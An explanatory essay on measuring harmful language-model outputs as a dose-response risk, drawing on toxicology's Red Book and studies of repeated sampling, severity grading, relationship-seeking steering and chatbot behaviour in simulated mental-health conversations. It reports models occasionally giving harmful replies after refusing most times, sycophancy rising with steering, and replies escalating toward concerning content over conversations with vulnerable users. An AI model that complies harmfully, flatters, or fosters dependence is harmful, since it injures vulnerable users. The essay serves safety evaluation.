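# Treating harmful AI outputs as a dose-response risk instead of a pass-fail test

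## From pass or fail to a rate of harm

Toxicologists use dose-response risk assessment to estimate how much harm a substance does at each level of exposure. Regulators use these estimates to set limits for pesticides, drinking water and workplace air. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pose a similar problem. They refuse most dangerous requests but occasionally give a harmful output, meaning a reply or action that a person or another model judges harmful by a stated standard. Such outputs are rare, but very many people use the models. Similarly, a trace of a contaminant in a big city's drinking water may leave nearly everyone unharmed and still make some people ill.

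Developers and researchers commonly use a pass-fail test to look for harmful outputs. The tester sends the model a list of dangerous requests, and a grader (a person or a model following fixed instructions) labels each reply as harmful or not. If few enough replies are labeled harmful, the model passes and is considered safe to release. Under the toxicologists' procedure, testers would instead determine how often harmful outputs occur, who receives them and what injuries follow.

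### Why one query gets different replies

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the model puts 99.99% of its probability on openings that lead to a refusal. Someone who sends that query once will almost certainly get a refusal, but if 10,000 people send it, about one of them will get a different opening, and that reply may go on to give instructions.

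A query's per-query probability is the chance that sending it once produces a harmful output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how often this probability is small but not zero. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test collection, and sent each one 10,000 times at temperature 1 to five models trained to refuse such requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to defeat that training. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

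Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature 0. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4 the share rose from 1% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, from 0.3% to 17.9%. These percentages count requests, so a request that drew one harmful reply and 9,999 refusals counts the same as one that drew harmful replies half the time. They also come from small models that do not reason before answering, so they are not estimates for a large commercial service. The same mechanism applies to commercial chatbots, though, because they also sample their replies.

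Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used fewer repeats and finer labels. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws). A grader labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and least for requests about self-harm. Some of this variation came from the grader. For Llama-3.1-8B, labels changed for 32% of requests under one grader and 27.3% under another.

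Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the variation. The company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial interfaces can still return different replies. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests changed label between seeds at that setting, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware and partly, again, because of the grader.

### What a pass-fail test concludes

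A test with one reply per request shows only that the grader found few or no harmful replies on that list in that run. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the test will miss it 9,999 times out of 10,000. Larsen found that a single reply from Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. One reply usually reflects the model's typical behavior, but it is a poor guide to rare exceptions and can mislead a buyer who wants the safer of two models. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B when they drew few replies per request, but to more requests beyond 1,000 draws.

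If a tester samples one reply to each of 876 requests, at the temperature the service uses, the share of harmful replies is an unbiased estimate of the average per-query probability of a harmful reply over those requests. But 876 replies are too few to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million, and a list of only dangerous requests is very different from the messages ordinary users send. The harmful-output rate, which is the average of the per-query probabilities over the traffic a model receives, is more useful for a release decision.

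An illustrative service shows why a tiny rate can matter. It has 100 million users, who together send 1 billion messages a day, or ten each on average. Its harmful-output rate is one in a million, which is 0.1 per 100,000 replies. The expected number of harmful outputs is then

1,000,000,000 messages × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 a day.

These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real company, but the scale is realistic. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. A tester who drew 10,000 messages at random from this traffic would find no harmful output 99 times in 100, and the model would pass. The risk to any one user is also slight, since about one user in 100,000 receives a harmful output on a given day. The seriousness of a thousand harmful outputs a day depends on what they contain and what people do with them, which neither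 the test result nor the rate measures.

Pass-fail tests are still useful because they take few resources to run and catch models that fail often. When a single harmful output could be catastrophic, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, whether the model can produce it at all may matter more than any average.

### Hazard, risk and dose

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard and risk, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech. A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, while risk is the chance that someone will be harmed under given conditions of exposure. A drum of concentrated weedkiller in a locked shed is a serious hazard but a small risk. The same weedkiller may be a larger risk in a town's water supply, even at a much lower concentration. The idea that the amount determines whether something is a poison goes back to Paracelsus, a sixteenth-century physician.

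The dose is the amount of the hazard that a person or population receives, and the response is the effect investigators count, or the share of those exposed who show it. If researchers feed groups of rats different amounts of a solvent, the dose might be milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and the response might be the share of rats that develop tumours. A dose-response curve shows the response at each dose.

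In these terms, a pass-fail test searches for a hazard. A tester who finds bomb-making instructions among a model's replies has shown that the model can produce them, but not how many people will ask for them, how often they will succeed or what will follow. Some chemical laws also consider only the hazard. The Delaney Clause of 1958, for example, bars US approval of any food additive shown to cause cancer, regardless of dose. Most chemical regulation goes further, and one report strongly influenced how it does so in the United States.

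### The four steps of risk assessment

During the 1970s, US agencies faced a surge of evidence about substances that might cause cancer after years of low exposure, as improved instruments found previously undetectable traces. Agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because they used different statistical assumptions, and both industry and public-interest groups sued. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, recounts these disputes in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter *Elicitation*.

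*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which most people in the field call the Red Book, is a study the US National Research Council produced at Congress's request. It divides risk assessment into four steps.

**Hazard identification** determines whether exposure to an agent can increase the incidence of a health condition. This is in theory a yes-or-no question, but definitive human data exist for few chemicals, so assessors rely on animal experiments, short-term laboratory tests and comparisons with the molecular structure of known carcinogens.

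**Dose-response assessment** characterizes how the incidence of an effect varies with the dose. The Red Book describes a difficulty that also arises in measuring rare outputs. The largest animal study at the time used 24,000 animals, yet it was designed to find only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often cared about risks as low as 1 in 100,000. To estimate such risks, they had to extend a curve far below the data, and several curves that fitted the experiment about equally well gave very different estimates at low doses.

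**Exposure assessment** estimates who encounters the agent, how much of it, how often, and for how long. Exposure depends heavily on how people use the agent. The committee gives the example of a solvent with toxic vapour, which one buyer uses outdoors and another uses in a small, badly ventilated room.

**Risk characterization** combines the dose-response and exposure assessments to estimate how much illness to expect, and includes the uncertainty from every earlier step.

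The scheme lasted. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, says in its own history that it built principles from the report into its practice. The *Risk Assessment Overview* from FEMA, the US disaster agency, describes the same four components.

### Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

The committee kept the decision about what to do separate from all four steps. It called that decision risk management, which means comparing possible regulations and choosing one after considering costs, engineering, law and politics. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is part of risk management because it requires a value judgment, which experiments can't provide. In Bogen's summary of the argument, when estimating a risk is merged with deciding what to do about it, officials can adjust the estimate to suit the policy they want, and a political choice can be mistaken for a scientific finding.

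The National Research Council acknowledged that risk assessment involves judgment. For example, the data do not settle which curve an assessor should use for doses that nobody has tested. The Council called such choices "risk assessment policy". It recommended writing guidelines for them in advance and having assessors explain in each assessment why they chose one inference over another. Tests of language models involve the same kind of choice. Examples include the cut-off of 0.75 that Angell and colleagues used and the choice of grader, which moved one of Larsen's figures by almost five percentage points. A developer who picks the cut-off after seeing the results could make the model look better without changing it.

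The committee also did not want a separate agency for risk assessment. It argued that moving scientists to one would not add to knowledge about the chemicals and would make assessments less responsive to the regulators who needed them. It asked instead for a clear conceptual distinction, written assessments and independent scientific review. Forty years later, the distinction is under strain. Bogen describes a recent memo in which the EPA's deputy administrator told staff to stop using the agency's central programme for assessing chemicals and gave the work to the agency's policy offices.

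### Proposals to learn from this tradition for AI

Bogen's essay takes its title from PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that persist in water and in blood. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont saw that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research caught up only decades later, when the chemicals were already in raincoats and food packaging. Bogen fears that AI will also be widely adopted before its harms are known. The essay cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who has likened AI to asbestos because both are useful, built in everywhere out of sight, and very hard to remove.

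The essay makes four recommendations. Public-interest groups should invest in measurement methods, because otherwise the companies that know the systems best will choose those methods. Policymakers should look beyond sudden, visible harms to ones that build up, such as a hiring tool that ranks certain candidates slightly lower every time. Risk assessors should keep their work separate from decisions about which risks to accept, so that companies and governments have to state openly how much risk they are taking on other people's behalf. And no one should use gaps in the science as an excuse to ignore harm that is already evident, especially from simpler systems that are easier to measure. The third recommendation comes from the Red Book and bears most directly on release decisions. Bogen observes that when a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how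 far the choice of test determined the conclusion in advance.

Bogen draws on the institutions of toxicology but not its calculations, and does not define a dose for a model or estimate a rate of harm. Public-health researchers have come closer to defining a dose. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) distinguish personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice, from ambient exposure, such as waiting in an emergency department where an algorithm sets the order of patients. They want researchers to record how intensely and how long people use AI, and to monitor groups who may be more vulnerable, such as adolescents. They also warn that moderate use may help people and extreme use may hurt them, in which case the dose-response curve would change direction, unlike the curve for a simple poison. Tempest-Walters (2025) proposes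 monitoring the outputs themselves and using recorded risk and accuracy scores as warning signs of failure, much as blood pressure is used for heart disease.

Parikh and colleagues are mainly interested in how months of AI use affect health, whereas Angell and colleagues estimate how often individual queries go wrong. Angell and colleagues start from the statistics of rare events rather than from toxicology. A full assessment would need both kinds of evidence. The table shows where each would fit. Its last row covers risk management, which lies outside the assessment.

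| Step | For a chemical | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can the substance cause this illness? | Can the model give this kind of harmful output, and could the output injure someone? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the share of people who fall ill change with the dose? | How does the chance of harm change with the number of queries or weeks of use? |
| Exposure assessment | Who takes in the substance, how much and for how long? | Who uses the model, what do they ask and how often? |
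| Risk characterization | How many cases of illness to expect, and how uncertain is the figure? | How many harmful outputs and injuries to expect, and how uncertain are the figures? |
| Risk management | Ban the substance, limit it, label it or permit it | Withhold the model, restrict it, add safeguards or release it |

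## What counts as the dose and what counts as the response

A language model has no equivalent of the toxicologist's milligrams per kilogram, so an assessor has to choose what to count as the dose. It could be the number of queries a whole service receives, the number of times someone repeats one query, the length of time one person uses a model, or the strength of some trait in the model. The assessor must also choose whether to count a harmful output, a change in the person who reads it, or an injury as the response.

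### Four possible doses

The total number of queries to a service is the natural dose for predicting how many harmful outputs the service will give. If traffic doubles and the mix of queries stays the same, the expected number of harmful outputs doubles. The dose-response curve is a straight line because each query adds a small probability to the expected total. This dose suits questions about population risk but is of little use for assessing risk to individual users, since no one person receives all the replies.

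For questions about misuse, a suitable dose is the number of attempts at one query. Someone who asks for weapon instructions and gets a refusal can send the same request again. The chance of at least one harmful reply grows with every attempt, even if the probability per attempt stays the same. Angell and colleagues measured doses of up to 10,000 attempts. A developer could use this kind of dose-response curve to decide how many refused requests to allow before suspending an account.

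The time one person spends using a chatbot is a suitable measure of dose for effects that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who spent more time each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it took place by text or voice, but participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked for longer.

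The strength of a trait is the right dose when a developer is deciding how a model should behave, for example how warm or flattering to make it. Experimenters can set this dose precisely and assign it at random, so they can test whether it causes an effect.

Toxicologists distinguish long exposure to a weak concentration from short exposure to a strong one, and assessors of AI outputs need to do the same. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Compared with people who used only the ordinary chatbot, eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's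 attitudes vary). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. An assessor who counted only weeks of exposure would have wrongly expected the covert persuasion to have the larger effect. However, the experiment does not isolate intensity, because the conversations also differed in how openly the chatbot argued.

### From an output to an injury

Suppose a user with bipolar disorder asks a chatbot about stopping medication, and the reply encourages it. A grader can label that reply harmful whatever the user does next. If the user comes to believe that the medication is unnecessary, the reply has contributed to a change in the user. If the user then stops taking it and ends up in hospital, that is an injury. Many people ignore bad advice, so counting every harmful output as an injury would overestimate the damage. Counting outputs can also miss harm, because a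 hundred replies that each look acceptable to a grader might together leave someone dependent on the chatbot. Estimating how often outputs lead to injuries requires separate data.

Outputs are the easiest response to measure because the tester needs no human participants. To measure a change in users, researchers have to follow people over time, and the result depends on when they look. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards. When the researchers contacted the same people later, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points. The first measurement alone would not have shown that most of the change was temporary.

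Not every lasting change is an injury. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that such bonds can be personally meaningful but concluded that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. Someone who misses a chatbot has changed, but an assessor would want evidence of damage to the person's health or daily life before calling that change an injury.

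### Grading severity

A yes-or-no label puts a mildly offensive joke and a detailed plan for violence in the same category. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, used a four-level scale instead (safe, low, medium and high). Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about hate, sex, violence and self-harm, and the researchers sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off. Annotators then rated the prompt and the reply separately.

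They rated 141 replies, or 11.3%, above safe. Of these, 95 were low, 39 medium and 7 high. Another model might give 7 low, 39 medium and 95 high replies, and a pass-fail count would still put it at 11.3%. The levels are ranks, so a high reply is not three times as bad as a low one, and averaging the scores would be misleading. It is safer to report the share of replies at or above each level:

| Severity | Replies at or above this level | Share of 1,250 |
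|---|---|---|
| Low | 141 | 11.3% |
| Medium | 46 | 3.7% |
| High | 7 | 0.6% |

An assessor could then draw a dose-response curve for each row and set a stricter limit for the most severe.

Rating the prompts as well as the replies shows whether a model lowers or raises the severity of harm. Replies were less severe than their prompts in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Most of the 36% were safe replies to safe prompts. Of the 40 replies in the 3%, 32 answered safe prompts. In one case, the prompt noted that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and the annotators rated the reply, which explained how the device crushed fingers, as medium violence. But 29 of those 32 replies reached only the low level, and all seven high replies answered prompts that were already harmful. A filter that checked only prompts would therefore miss 32 harmful replies but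 none of the most severe, a difference that yes-or-no labels would not show.

The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, so these percentages don't estimate rates in ordinary traffic. Applying the scale automatically is also difficult. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade the replies, it reproduced 48% of the harmful labels that people had assigned, and people agreed with only 23% of the harmful labels it assigned.

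### A trial that varied the dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial much like a toxicologist's dosing experiment. The dose was the strength of a trait they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

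The researchers controlled this trait inside Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained another list, a steering vector, and added a multiple of it at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The dose is the multiplier λ, which was set to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, negative values make it colder and more formal, and positive values make it seek a relationship. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings. Perceived relationship-seeking rose in a straight line with λ, while the replies stayed almost equally coherent. However, the model's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also rose, from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of λ, −1.5 to +1.5.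 Some of the effects may therefore come from sycophancy rather than relationship-seeking.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model had access to their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Because the researchers did not randomly divide people between the two studies, differences between them are only associations.

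The table compares people with a positive λ to people with a negative λ. Points are on a scale from 0 to 100, and health is measured in standard deviations.

| Response | Difference |
|---|---|
| Found the model engaging | +7.4 points |
| Found the model likeable | +5.4 points |
| Found the model helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 points |
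| Felt understood | +10.3 points |
| Relied on the model | +2.7 points |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

The appeal of relationship-seeking models faded with use, with their lead in engagement falling from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. But sadness at parting increased by about 2 points a week across all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking models. Much of this increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as after a single session.

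Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they missed the model more over time while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fitted this pattern. Epidemiologists would call 23 the number needed to harm. The "harm" here is a pattern in questionnaire answers, so it counts as a change in the user rather than an injury.

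Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health, measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, their emotional health had not worsened, while the policy group's had improved. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have gained elsewhere.

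An average can hide rare injuries. If a month of use seriously harmed one person in 10,000, a trial of 2,028 people would most likely include no one harmed this way.

### When a larger dose has a smaller effect

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = +0.5 and were lower at +1. Toxicologists call a curve that changes direction non-monotonic. Kirk and colleagues allowed for this by fitting curves of the form

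response = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

For these outcomes, b was positive and c and d were negative, so the response rises at small positive doses, where the linear term dominates, and falls at larger ones, where the squared and cubed terms outweigh it. People perceived steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased, so a failure of the steering does not explain the fall. The researchers suspect that very effusive models put people off, much as almost-human robots do. The shape also depends on which response is measured, since belief that AI systems are really conscious rose in a straight line over the same five doses.

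Methods that assume a larger dose has a larger effect can give wrong results when the response peaks at a moderate dose. Regulators usually set a maximum dose and treat everything below it as safer, but a developer who reduced λ from +1 to +0.5 as a precaution would make users more attached. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a relationship-seeking level equivalent to λ = 0.28, so making such a model somewhat warmer would move it towards the peak. Testing only the highest dose would also underestimate the effect at moderate doses.

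Comparing averages can also hide an effect. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models but also fairly common with the coldest model. The average for all positive doses therefore did not differ significantly from the average for all negative doses, even though the goodbye rate varied with λ.

Standard trend tests have a similar weakness. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received 0, 500 or 1,000 additional training examples and answered 240 test requests at each dose. The number of harmful replies was 9 (3.8%), then 23 (9.6%), then 15 (6.2%). The paper's Cochran-Armitage test, which checks for a steady rise or fall, found no significant trend (p = 0.268, where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real trend). With equal groups and evenly spaced doses, the test essentially subtracts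 the count at the lowest dose from the count at the highest, here 15 − 9 = 6, and the middle group affects only the estimate of random variation. Yet a direct comparison of the first two groups gave p = 0.017. The later fall could easily be chance (p = 0.237), so these data do not establish a peak, but they show how a trend test can miss a rise at the middle dose.

Other curves rise and then level off. *No Safe Dose* (2026) takes as its dose p, the share of unsafe images in an image generator's training data, and fits the Hill equation, a common curve in pharmacology:

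unsafe output rate = q₀ + Δq × pⁿ / (EC₅₀ⁿ + pⁿ)

Here q₀ is the rate with no unsafe training images, Δq is the largest possible increase, EC₅₀ is the dose that produces half of that increase, and n controls the steepness. The fitted EC₅₀ was 1.2%, and the unsafe output rate levelled off at about 27%. The curve never falls as the dose rises, but it is nearly flat beyond a few percent. Removing half the unsafe images from a heavily contaminated collection would therefore reduce the unsafe output rate only slightly.

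### How risk changes over a conversation

The number of turns in a conversation is a short-term version of length of use. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used an automated audit called SIM-VAIL to measure how chatbots' replies change from turn to turn. One language model played a user with a psychological vulnerability, a chatbot replied, and another model scored the replies.

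The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action or relying on the chatbot emotionally. They ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times against each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user marked the chatbot as having failed. The scoring model rated 13 aspects of mental-health risk from 1 to 10, including an overall score for concerning behavior.

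Concerning behavior increased as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: staying at low risk, escalating gradually, escalating early and staying high, and escalating then recovering. These groups overlap considerably, so they are better read as rough types than as distinct kinds. The chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, close to the minimum. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst.

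Two checks support the finding that risk rises. The scoring model judged each turn separately, so the rise does not simply reflect longer transcripts. Some conversations had stopped early, and extending them to ten turns changed the average overall score by only 0.23 points. Individual scores are less certain. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of exchanges, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between pairs of doctors was even lower, at 0.41.

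It is harder to tell whether the length of a conversation causes the rise. The model playing the user had instructions to draw out unsafe replies, so its later messages may have been more provocative. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the user message before a seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, the new reply scored much lower. Rewriting the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply also lowered scores by about 0.4 points over the next five turns. The scores therefore depend on what each side writes, which a count of turns does not capture.

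The doctors found most of the simulated messages realistic. But psychiatrists wrote the profiles to put chatbots under stress, not to match the mix of people who use them. A real user might also close the app or phone a friend. SIM-VAIL measures concerning outputs under difficult conditions. It does not estimate how often real conversations produce such outputs or how many people they injure.

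## How small per-query probabilities add up

A per-query probability is the chance that a single try produces a harmful output. People resend queries, and a large service answers similar questions all day, so an assessor also needs to know how that risk adds up over many tries. The answer depends on whether the assessor wants the probability of at least one harmful output or the expected number of them, and on whether some queries are riskier than others.

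### The chance of at least one harmful output

Suppose a query has probability p of getting a harmful output, and someone sends it n times. Each try avoids harm with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that one reply doesn't affect the chance of harm in the next, the probability that all n avoid harm is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Therefore

chance of at least one harmful output = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

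When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to exp(−np), the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −np. This gives the approximation

chance of at least one harmful output ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

The chance of at least one harmful output here depends only on np, the number of tries times the probability per try. A thousand tries at one in 10,000 carry about the same chance as a hundred tries at one in 1,000. When np is well below 1, the chance is roughly np itself, so doubling the tries doubles the chance. At higher values of np, the chance rises more slowly because it cannot exceed 1. The table shows this for p = 1/10,000.

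| Tries (n) | np | Chance of at least one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% |

The formula assumes that replies fail independently. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes this assumption but calls it a practical approximation, because server conditions could make replies fail together. The assumption is most reasonable when each try starts a new conversation. Within one conversation, earlier messages can change p, as in the mental-health audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, and the formula no longer applies.

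### The single-hit model

Microbiologists use the same formula for infections. It appears in guidance on microbes in food from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. If someone swallows exactly n bacteria, and each independently has probability p of getting past the body's defences and starting an infection, the chance of infection is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is called the single-hit model because one surviving bacterium is enough to cause an infection. For a language model, n is the number of tries, p is the chance that each try produces a harmful output, and the formula gives the chance of at least one harmful output.

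Assessors rarely know how many bacteria a person swallowed, but they may know the average number per serving, D. They usually assume the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a fixed average rate. *Bayesian Methods for Modeling Cumulative Exposure to Extensive Environmental Health Hazards* (2024) states that if each bacterium causes infection with probability r, the number that do so also follows a Poisson distribution, with average rD. The probability that this number is zero is exp(−rD), so the chance of infection is exactly 1 − exp(−rD).

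Toxicologists call this curve the one-hit model and have used it for substances that cause cancer. A chemical dose d is a continuous amount rather than a count, so they assume that the average number of critical hits to a cell is qd, where q is a constant for the substance. The chance of at least one hit is then 1 − exp(−qd). At low doses this is approximately qd, which is the linear no-threshold model. Under that model, halving the dose halves the risk, and only a dose of zero has no risk. Because many cancers require several changes in a cell, toxicologists also developed multi-step models.

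Earlier guidelines from FAO report that experiments have generally supported the idea that bacteria act independently, although some bacteria signal to one another and switch on harmful genes only when they are numerous. Such cooperation could make each bacterium more dangerous as the dose grows.

In the single-hit model, any dose above zero carries some risk. In the 2004 estimates that FAO's guidance reproduces, a single cell of the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* had about a one in a trillion chance of making a vulnerable person ill, so a serving with a million cells carried a risk of about one in a million. Newer data suggest a much higher risk per cell. FAO advises against the term "minimal infective dose" because even a very low dose can cause illness. Likewise, if p is above zero, even one try can produce a harmful output.

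### The expected number of harmful outputs

The expected number of harmful outputs is a different quantity from the chance of at least one:

expected number = n × average per-query probability

If each of n queries has probability p of producing a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs is np. When np is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one harmful output, so the two are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of harm, and approximate the chance of at least one harmful output as np = 1, which is actually the expected number. If the queries are independent, the chance is 63%. About 37% of days would have no harmful output, 37% would have one and 26% would have more.

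The illustrative service described earlier handles a billion messages a day with a harmful output rate of one in a million, so at least one harmful output a day is practically certain. If the developer made the model 100 times safer, the expected number would fall from 1,000 a day to 10, but at least one would still be practically certain. The expected number therefore shows the improvement better. For a single user, the chance of at least one harmful output is more informative. Someone who sends ten messages a day for a year sends 3,650, and at the original rate has a 0.36% chance of receiving at least one.

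The expected number of harmful outputs depends only on the average probability, however the risk is spread over queries. Suppose two services each receive a million messages, consisting of 1,000 different queries sent 1,000 times each. In service A, every query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output. In service B, one query has a one in 100 chance and the rest have none. The average probability is the same, so the expected number is ten for both services. But a person who sends the risky query to service B 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful output, compared with 0.1% for any query sent 100 times to service A. The developer of service B could remove all the risk by fixing that one query, but couldn't learn this from the expected number alone.

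The expected number would still be ten if the outputs were correlated, for example because a faulty update caused several failures at once. Correlation changes how much the number varies from day to day, and therefore the chance of a day with none.

Probabilities also need a stated denominator. FAO gives the example of a 0.0001 probability that a tin of food contains botulinum toxin. At that rate, 10 million tins would include about 1,000 toxic ones. A 0.01 probability that one toxic tin appears anywhere in the world in a year is 100 times larger, yet it means only one toxic tin per century. For a language model, "one in 10,000" could refer to replies, users or days of operation, which would be very different risks.

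### When some queries are riskier than others

Real queries vary in risk much more than those of service A. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. The density at p is proportional to

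p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and the average of p is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density is highest near p = 0, which suits a model that almost always refuses many of the requests.

To find the chance of at least one harmful output after N tries at a randomly chosen query, one averages (1 − p)^N over the distribution and subtracts the result from 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The average is therefore a ratio of two values of the Beta function B, the integral that scales the density so that its total is 1:

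chance of at least one harmful output = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

For example, α = 0.4 and β = 4 give an average p of 0.4/4.4, or about 0.09. The α and β values come from a simulation by Feng and colleagues, so they don't describe a particular model. The table compares this distribution with a case in which every query has the average probability.

| Tries at one query | Chance if every query has p = 0.09 | Chance with the Beta distribution |
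|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 89.4% |

The two columns agree after one try, but after 100 tries about 26% of the queries under the Beta distribution have still produced nothing harmful. This is because about 30% of the queries have a probability below 1%, and 12% are below 0.1%. The riskiest queries produce a harmful output within a few tries, and trying them again doesn't raise the share of queries that have produced one. For any given average probability, spreading the probabilities out across queries lowers the chance that repeated tries at a random query produce at least one harmful output.

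Another way to see this is to ask what a refusal tells the tester. After k harmless replies to a query, the chance that the next reply is harmful is

α/(α + β + k)

The estimated probability that the next reply to the same query will be harmful starts at 9.1% and falls to 2.8% after ten harmless replies and 0.4% after 100. It falls because each harmless reply is evidence that the tester has picked one of the less risky queries, not because the model has become safer.

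The difference matters to a developer deciding how many retries to allow. If every query had the average probability of producing a harmful output, 95% of queries would produce one within 32 tries. With the Beta distribution, reaching 95% would take about 6,600 tries per query.

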